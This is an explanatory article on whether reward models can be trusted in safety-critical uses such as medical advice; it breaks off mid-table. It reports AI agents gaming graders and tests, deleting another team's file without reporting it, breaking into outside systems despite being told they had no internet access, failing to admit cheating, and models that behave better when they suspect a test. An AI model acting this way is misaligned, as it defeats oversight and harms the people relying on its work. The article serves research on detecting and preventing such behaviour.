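# Testing whether a reward model can be trusted in safety-critical uses

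## Reward models and how they come to be exploited

A reward model is a model trained to score responses to prompts in place of a person or an expert. Developers of large language models use reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive. A single training run can require judging several million responses, more than any panel of raters could read. Mistakes in the scores carry over into whatever the developers build on them.

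Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can cause death, injury or comparable harm, as with flight controls, railway signals and pacemakers. The maker of such a system must show that it is safe enough before anyone relies on it. Language models now draft documents in which a mistake can do this kind of harm. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (Thomas, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a scorer for machine-written chest X-ray reports. The paper notes that one wrong sentence, for instance about a collapsed lung, can lead to a misdiagnosis or the wrong treatment. A scorer that misses such a sentence has failed, even if it performs well on average.

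### From rankings to a score

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, because people generally find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described the method that much later work follows. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, and the data for the reward model covered 33,000 prompts.

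A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns such pairs into scores. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference d between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score(A) − score(B)

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% probability, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices raters made. The loss for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice.

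Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 0.5. The difference of 1.5 corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.82 that a rater prefers A. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.20 and training changes little. If the rater chose B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.18, the loss is 1.70 and the update raises B's score relative to A's.

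If the two scores had been 102.0 and 100.5, the probability and the loss would have been the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding any constant to every score leaves both unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero and no point on it means "safe" or "correct". The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). A score of 3 on a dosing question therefore need not mean the same as a score of 3 on a question about travel insurance. Anyone who plans to hold back every answer below some cut-off has to use answers that someone has checked to find out what the cut-off corresponds to.

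Reward models also match human judgment only loosely. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of labelers who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. Part of the shortfall is disagreement between people, which no scorer could predict, and part is error, but the accuracy figure does not separate the two.

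### Other kinds of scorer

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which gives one number for a whole response. A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning and is trained on data with a label for every step. In the system that Thomas and colleagues built, a step is a sentence of the report, and the output is the probability that the sentence is correct, given the clinical notes and the sentences before it. Someone must then decide how to combine the sentence scores. Averaging them can mask a low score for one false sentence among nine true ones, which taking the minimum would reveal.

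That system shows how indirect a scorer's measurement can be. Its labels came from another language model, which was 80% accurate on its own test set, rather than from radiologists. The scorer also receives only the notes and the report, not the X-ray, so it can learn which sentences tend to be wrong but can't check a plausible sentence against the image.

An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade outputs, without training it for that purpose. The prompt often includes a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge scores one at a time, and a program adds up the scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no single right answer, though the results then depend strongly on the judge. The textbook reports that judges tend to score lower than purpose-trained reward models on tests. The gap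 varies by subject, though. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the best scalar model averaged 84.1% and the judge Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5%, but on mathematics the judge led by 89.8% to 77.6%. Both models are now more than a year old.

Developers may not need a learned reward model when a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained this way. A rule compared its final answer to a maths problem with the known one, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen them exploited in large-scale training. They did use them for helpfulness and safety, where they had no answer key. They trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled "safe" or "unsafe", which gives its scores a fixed meaning that training on comparisons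 between responses cannot.

Most safety-critical questions resemble the second group. A unit test can confirm that a dose calculator returns the right number for a given weight, but no program can check whether advice to a frightened patient was sound. Even when a program can compute the reward, it can miss bad reasoning, because a correct guess with a made-up derivation still gets full marks when graded against an answer key.

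### Four uses

Reward models have four main uses, and they differ in how hard they press on the scorer's mistakes.

Reward models are used most heavily to train language models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy.

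In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change. Thomas and colleagues used n = 128.

Data filtering applies the same idea to a training set. Developers score a large pool of responses with a reward model, keep the highest-scoring ones and train a later model on them. Any overrated responses they keep become examples for the later model to imitate.

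The last use is deciding at run time whether to release or hold an output. *READY or Not* (2026) formalises the simplest version, using a clinical audit as its case study. The system accepts a result if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person, so overall reliability depends on the reviewers as well as the score. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) presents a method for choosing which X-ray reports to release that bounds the expected risk among those released.

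A gate of this sort is under optimisation pressure whenever an agent can retry until something passes, even if nobody is training anything against it. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), rules and an LLM checker blocked outputs from AI agents 595 times, and only 191 of the blocks (32%) were justified. A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block. Sometimes the agent had deleted only the claim that triggered the block and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

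### How optimisation reaches the errors

True quality is what the score is meant to track, such as clinical correctness, as established by the best independent check available. Training labels can differ from it from the start. For example, OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the company really cared about.

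Reward hacking means gaining score in ways that do not improve true quality, or that make it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The standard illustration does not involve a learned score. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent trained on a boat-racing game received points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

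Loopholes in a learned score are harder to see because nobody wrote them. A model fitted to limited data is wrong somewhere. On responses like those in its training set, it overrates some and underrates others, and an accuracy figure averages over these errors. Optimisation favours outputs with high scores, whether they are good or merely overrated, so overrated outputs accumulate among those selected while underrated ones drop out. Strong optimisation also produces kinds of text that were rare in the training data, so the data does little to constrain their scores. More data of the same kind may not help. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many different reward functions fit the same set of preferences, however large the set.

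Training can greatly amplify a reward model's errors. In the ideal end state of training with a KL penalty of strength β, the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β). Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model scores one of them 0.1 too high. With β at 0.02, the value in one of Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, the overrated response ends up e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the other. This ratio grows exponentially with the error, and it grows faster when β is smaller, meaning the penalty is weaker. Actual training stops short of the ideal end state, and whether 0.1 is a large error depends on the spread of the scores.

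The score and true quality usually rise together at first. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. To limit this, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, having found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

The radiology scorer may be an example that involves no training. Selecting the report with the highest average sentence score from 128 candidates gave 0.308 on a measure of how well a report's findings match the radiologist's. Unselected reports from the same generator scored 0.329 in another of the paper's experiments, though differences in how the reports were sampled may explain some of that gap. Thomas and colleagues raised the result to 0.357 by first grouping candidates that reported the same findings and adding up the scores within each group, so that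 a single overrated report could no longer be selected on its own score alone.

### Length, confidence and flattery

The best-documented errors concern style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared reward models' choices with those of three human raters on 100 pairs per feature. Across five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases and chose the exaggerated version 60.1% of the time. Some of this bias can be traced to the training data. When only one of two responses used a list, the people who labelled the data chose that response 65.5% of the time, so a model that rewards lists has learned a real pattern and applied it too strongly.

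Reward models can now be biased either for or against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to discourage wordiness, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. A test that checks only for a preference for long answers would miss this opposite bias.

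A bias towards confident tone is more serious in medicine, where "possible small effusion" may be exactly the right thing to write. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The model therefore penalised hedging rather than favouring emphasis. The human raters behind the data also marked hedging down, so a reward model that fit those raters perfectly would have the same fault. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a related bias towards responses with a high confidence rating attached. All five newer models that Fein and colleagues tested ranked blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged.

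However, a policy does not always pick up the biases of its reward model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against one of the same five reward models, and its expressed confidence did not change. Confidence rose and accuracy on open-ended questions fell only after they added a length penalty. A test on fixed pairs can reveal an error in a reward model, but it does not show whether a given optimiser will exploit that error.

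How much a scorer favours flattery depends on its type. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people, while purpose-trained reward models chose it about as often as people did. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures need rechecking on current ones. Fein and colleagues still found a bias towards flattery in the purpose-trained models they tested, and the simple correction that worked for length and hedging did not fix it.

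### A weak scorer and a cheating policy

An exploit is an output, or kind of output, that a reward model scores far above its true quality. It is a property of the reward model and exists even if no policy has yet produced the output. How readily a policy learns to produce such outputs, and whether the behavior generalizes to new tasks, are properties of the policy. People often cite evidence about the reward model as if it answered questions about the policy, or the reverse.

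EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows that models may not readily learn to exploit a flawed reward. The research group assembled about 750 coding problems with deliberately weak scoring that allowed 26 types of exploit, but it had trouble getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that their choice of model was the reason. In separate fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried cheating over from one coding problem to others much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did. Someone who had tried only Qwen 3 might have concluded that the scoring was sound.

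Reward hacking by a policy does not always show a flaw in a particular reward model. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into levels that range from padding an answer to rewriting the tests used to grade it. If a coding agent rewrites its tests, that is evidence of a problem with the agent and with access to the test files, but not of whether a reward model for medical advice overrates confident answers. A policy can also drift into long or overconfident answers with no disposition to cheat, because each update slightly favoured them.

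Reward models and policies therefore call for different tests. To test a reward model, the tester looks for outputs it overrates, using any source, including handwritten examples and several policies, and compares its scores with the outputs' true quality. To test a policy, the tester gives it a chance to cheat and records what it does. Replacing the policy makes the policy's test results out of date, but the exploits found in the reward model remain, and the new policy may produce others that the old one never did.

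## What has happened where exploitable rewards were trusted

### A flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began rolling the update back. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company treated this as a safety concern, partly because people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

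OpenAI trains these models against several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a policy can raise the signal by agreeing more. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. A few days earlier, in a shorter account titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

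That explanation is provisional. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed.

The update did well on nearly everything OpenAI measured before launch. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Safety evaluations concentrated on harm done by malicious users, with some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the user data were positive, and later called that the wrong decision.

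The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem because it counted thumbs-up presses, preferences between paired answers and usage, while the training reward also counted thumbs-up presses. A model that had learned to please users would do well on both. To find out whether rewarding thumbs-up presses encouraged the wrong behavior, OpenAI needed a measure of quality that did not depend on users' approval. The closest it had was the testers' unease, but it had not made that grounds for stopping a release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

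### Goblins

A second case at OpenAI did little harm, and the company traced it in much more detail. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models took to mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained with a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. That reward unintentionally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

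The first sign of a problem came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had spiked. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the overall level did not look alarming at the time. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that it was concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

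OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Anyone who keeps training outputs and their scores can repeat this comparison for another word or habit, but they have to know what to look for. A slight preference for leaving out a drug's side effects would be harder to find than "goblin" because it would have no keyword to search for.

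The habit also spread to responses the reward did not cover. The Nerdy personality accounted for only one response in forty, and OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. Yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt, so testing only under it would have missed much of the effect. The company thinks that outputs from reinforcement learning, some of which mentioned creatures, became examples for later training and made the model more likely to produce them. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

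### Diagnoses that please the judge

Reward hacking has also occurred in medical work, though both cases here come from research and neither harmed a patient.

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to diagnose pathology cases. The model read a patient's history and a description of the tissue, listed possible diseases in order of likelihood, and asked for further examinations. If the correct disease stood at position i in a list of n diseases, the diagnostic part of the reward was

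e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

and otherwise it was zero. The setting τ controls how steeply the reward falls with position. At 0.8, the value for the first round, a list of three diseases earns 0.73 if the first is correct, 0.21 if the second is and 0.06 if the third is. A list with a single, correct disease earns 1. Hua and colleagues proved that the formula favours putting the correct disease early and keeping the list short.

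Those proofs assume there is a way to tell whether a listed disease is the correct one. An LLM judge, a larger model, decided this by comparing each entry with the confirmed diagnosis. It tended to accept vague descriptions that fit many diseases, and the policy learned to write them. Under the formula, one vague entry that the judge accepts earns the full 1.0, more than a careful list of three with the right answer on top. The vague entry may be useless to a doctor, since the goal is to tell similar diseases apart.

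The policy also learned to append rare diseases to every case, and some of its diagnoses were impossible for a patient of that sex. The padding is more surprising, because the reward formula should discourage it. Adding a disease raises the expected reward only if that disease is more likely to be correct than the weighted average of those already on the list. Hua and colleagues attribute the padding to corner cases in the training data. They collected the 959 training cases from a pathology website and a medical journal, where unusual diseases probably appear more often than in a clinic, so a guess that would be poor in practice could raise the reward in training.

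Hua and colleagues added a penalty of 0.3 for answers that contradicted the facts of the case or basic medical knowledge. To catch vagueness, they compared each answer with the diseases that the original doctors had considered and rejected, because a diagnosis that matches most of them is too broad. But only 384 of the 959 cases included a list of rejected diseases. To avoid measuring only agreement with the training judge, they used three stronger language models to grade the final system, and a human expert reviewed 50 cases.

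### Information from the future

In the other medical case, the score came from a fixed formula rather than a learned model. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a model that predicts which hospital patients will die. The agents tried to maximise AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. They could choose among many inputs, some of which hospitals record only later, such as the total length of stay or the procedures a patient had. These later inputs raise the score on old records but are useless for a new patient, because nobody knows them yet.

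In September 2026, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose at least one input with information from after admission in all 10 runs when the instructions did not mention timing. When the instructions told them to predict at admission, neither model chose such an input in any of 10 runs. In August, with a similar instruction, two older models still used later information, DeepSeek-chat in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 of 10. Claude Fable 5.1 used no later information in a run without the instruction.

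This choice need not reflect dishonesty, since a simple program that adds whichever input most improves the score made the same one without a language model. Bao and colleagues therefore use "reward hacking" to describe what an agent selected, without attributing intent. With the newer models, most of the fault lay in an objective that left out a rule any clinical statistician would have assumed.

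The cheating barely changed AUROC, the metric on which the agents competed. It was much clearer in AUPRC, which gives more weight to how many of the patients flagged as high-risk actually die. On synthetic hospital data, one simple model's AUPRC fell from 0.45 to 0.27 when Bao and colleagues removed the leaking inputs. Making AUPRC the target did not help, because the simple program selected the same inputs. A filter for suspicious names also failed. Tracing each input to its source and checking when the hospital would have recorded it did work. Independent clinical experts have not yet validated the benchmark's rules, and ten runs per condition leave a lot of room for error, so the results are better evidence of the mechanism than of how often it occurs in practice.

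### From cheating to worse conduct

These exploits stayed close to the task, except for the goblins, which spread beyond it. More worryingly, a model rewarded for cheating may learn something more general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) as evidence that training on overt cheating increases misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a similar result from Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026), in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. Experiments like these use environments that researchers deliberately leave open to cheating, so they show what can happen when training rewards cheating but don't estimate how often ordinary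 training rewards it.

OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research studied a real training run in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader might be a reward model, a test script or a monitor. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that seeks a high score and one that tries to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

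Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, describing a world where OpenAI's automatic grader rewards completing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. They put the grader and the leadership in conflict because changing only the belief about the grader would have been ambiguous. A model might then infer that users and developers also want what the grader rewards.

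Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a coding task that they could finish only by using it. The models were checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

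The 87% figure was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the invented grader did not make an honest model lie. The model usually broke its promise, but the documents describing a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promise. That is good news if the grader actually rewards honesty and the model continues to believe that it does.

The researchers also tested choices with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their preferences among those three changed much less. But on two of the four main evaluations, the shift toward the grader was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

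To test whether the method was detecting something else, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please every time. On the other three evaluations, it showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers think they had trained that version less successfully, which is plausible, but an imperfect measurement could produce the same result.

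They then tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat. After that training, the average shift towards the grader on one coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. According to the accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the smaller change fits Redwood's view that Kimi had absorbed the cheating less deeply. A model can also cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without a general tendency to do what its grader rewards.

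None of this measures reward-seeking in a released product, but it matters for how long a repair to a reward model will last. Fixing the reward model may be enough to stop a policy with one bad habit, but a policy that tracks its grader would be expected to search for another kind of answer that the reward model overrates.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether its actions are aimed at the grader. In the study's reward-seeking evaluations, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%.

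Audits before release can also miss serious problems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, after being told they had no internet access. The company said its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic found no single root cause. It found cases of the same biased reasoning in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the incidents are weak evidence that flawed rewards taught the behavior. They are much stronger evidence that a clean audit applies only to the situations tested.

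### How often current agents cheat

The widest recent comparison is the reward-hacking test in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The test runs 20 models as agents through 25 scenarios and scores each model by the average share of runs in which it cheated. The lowest score was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest, according to Faisal's report on the results, was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

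| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, which leaves wide margins of error. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leaders is uncertain. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

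"Cheating" here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Other tests give very different rates. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs on its cybersecurity evaluations and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Models often failed to admit it afterwards. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* paper reports exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of coding tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking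 in AI September 2026* (2026). These figures do not show a trend, because each applies to a particular model on a particular set of tasks, and the definitions of cheating also differ.

In Gray Swan's test, newer models look better than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Opus 5. The simplest explanation is that developers have become better at training against cheating, and some direct evidence supports this. When Anthropic recreated part of its worst incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. Adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning also reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation.

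The less comfortable explanation is that the newer models have learned that graders now reward not cheating. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and writes the code the user would prefer. They chose the transcript for illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and the company is cautious about applying the lower rates to the real world. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from memorising them, but a model can still recognise that an unfamiliar item is a test.

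Both explanations could be partly right. The evidence for better training is more direct, since Anthropic changed the training and saw the behavior change, whereas the strongest evidence for reward-seeking comes from o3 checkpoints without safety training. But both explanations predict a low cheating rate as long as the model thinks someone is checking. To tell them apart, researchers would need to run something like the experiment with contrasting beliefs on the models now in use.

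Whichever explanation is right, the tracker tests agents, not reward models, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is no evidence that any particular scorer is free of exploits.

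## Setting the requirement for a given use

Nobody can test whether a reward model is "robust to reward hacking" until someone has decided what counts as a failure. A testable requirement specifies the decision that depends on the score, the harmful outputs that the reward model should not favour, how hard an optimiser will search for those outputs, and the highest acceptable rate of each kind of error. Without that rate, a test cannot check whether the reward model meets the requirement.

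### An assistant that answers patients

In a hypothetical example, a group of clinics receives 1,000 messages a day from patients, and a language model drafts the replies. The clinics use scores from one reward model to train the language model, pick the best of 16 drafts for each message, and decide whether that draft goes straight to the patient or waits for a nurse.

The clinics' doctors first list the replies that would do harm. These include telling someone with signs of a heart attack to wait for an appointment, approving a dangerous combination of medicines, changing a dose without a doctor's agreement, and reporting a test result that is not in the patient's record. Each entry is more specific than "bad advice", so testers can write a harmful reply and a safe one to the same message and check which one the reward model scores higher.

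The doctors then set two limits. At most one message in 10,000 may lead to a harmful reply reaching a patient, and at most 5% of good replies may be held for a nurse. The second limit is needed because a gate could meet the first by holding every reply.

Even the first limit is too loose for emergencies. Suppose one message in 200 describes an emergency. The assistant could then mishandle one emergency in 50 and still harm only one patient per 10,000 messages. The doctors therefore need a separate limit, counted per emergency message.

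The three jobs are sensitive to different errors. In training, even a small error matters if it is consistent. Random errors in scoring similar replies tend to cancel out over many updates, but if every reply that skips the question about allergies scores 0.1 too high, the updates will consistently favor skipping it. When the reward model is used to choose among 16 drafts, only the top-scoring draft is kept. A harmful draft that scores below the best safe one is discarded, so the dangerous error is an occasional very high score for a harmful draft.

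The gate is the only use that compares scores across different messages, so it is the only one that goes wrong if every reply about dosing scores two points too high. A reward model can therefore pass every test that compares pairs of replies to the same message and still be unfit to run the gate.

### How selection multiplies rare exploits

Suppose a share e of the assistant's drafts are exploits, and every exploit outscores every honest reply. The chance that a single draft is honest is 1 − e, so the chance that n independent drafts are all honest is (1 − e)^n. In every other case at least one exploit is present, and it wins. Best-of-n therefore returns an exploit with probability

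1 − (1 − e)^n

If one draft in 1,000 is an exploit, the probabilities are as follows.

| Drafts compared | Chance of returning an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

When the result is small, it is close to n × e, so choosing among 16 drafts makes a rare exploit about 16 times as common. To keep harmful selections below one in 10,000 messages, the clinics therefore need fewer than one exploit per 160,000 drafts, and demonstrating a rate that low takes a great many tests.

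The formula gives the worst case for a given e because it assumes that best-of-n returns an exploit whenever one is among the drafts. If some exploits score lower than good honest replies, the true chance is smaller. The share of exploits may also vary between messages. If exploits make up a tenth of the drafts for 1% of messages and none for the rest, the average share is still 0.1%, and the overall chance of returning an exploit falls from 1.6% to 0.8%. But the chance is 81% on the affected messages, so if those are the ones about chest pain, the overall figure greatly understates the risk to the people who send them.

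The gate may add little protection after this step, because it releases replies with high scores, and an exploit that has just beaten 15 other drafts has a high score. Even if the gate has an excellent catch rate on ordinary harmful drafts, the clinics may still know almost nothing about how well it catches the harmful drafts that win the selection. The testers should measure the catch rate on winning replies, or the clinics should run the gate with a scorer that makes different mistakes from the one that picks the winner.

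Retries increase the pressure on a gate in the same way. If each version of a harmful draft has a 2% chance of passing and the assistant can submit up to five versions, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, assuming the attempts are independent. The chance could be higher if the assistant learns from each rejection.

Training is different because it changes e itself. By the formula given earlier for a KL penalty of strength β, the odds of an exploit grow by a factor of up to exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the exploit's advantage in score. Suppose one draft in a million is an exploit before training, every exploit scores 1 point above every honest reply, and β is 0.1. The factor is about 22,000, so exploits make up 2.2% of drafts after training. Best-of-16 then returns an exploit for 29% of messages. A tester who had sampled 10,000 drafts before training would probably have seen no exploits.

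With these figures, the clinics can write a requirement for each job.

| | Training | Best of 16 | Release or hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which replies become more likely | Which draft goes to the gate | Whether a nurse reads the reply first |
| Error to look for | Consistent overrating, even if slight | A harmful draft with the top score | A harmful reply above the cut-off, or a good one below it |
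| Pressure | Two million scored replies, at a stated β | 16 drafts per message | The winning draft, with up to five attempts |
| Tolerable rate | One harmful draft in 160,000 after training | One harmful selection in 10,000 messages | One harmful release in 10,000 messages, and 5% of good replies held |

The figures in the first two columns are calculated as if the gate caught no harmful drafts. If tests on winning drafts showed that the gate catches 90% of the harmful ones, the clinics could accept one harmful selection in 1,000 messages and one harmful draft in 16,000.

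The requirement should also name the policy whose replies the testers will use. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of data and measured how often each ranked pairs of replies correctly, with another reward model in place of human judgment. The one trained only on an existing public dataset ranked 76.2% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy it would train. The one trained only on that policy's outputs ranked 63.0% of the public pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. Someone choosing by accuracy on the public dataset would have picked the reward model that was worse at ranking the policy's own replies. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this weakness were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

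### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A stricter buyer might ask for a reward model that no policy could exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when that is possible. The paper defines a score and true quality as "hackable" if some policy A has a higher expected score than another policy B but lower expected true quality. If no such pair exists, raising the expected score can never lower expected true quality.

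A reward model for safety-critical use must do more than rank every reply correctly. Suppose a patient reports a rash and the assistant can't tell which of two causes it has. It can refer the patient to a doctor, or it can confidently name one cause and be right half the time.

| Reply | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
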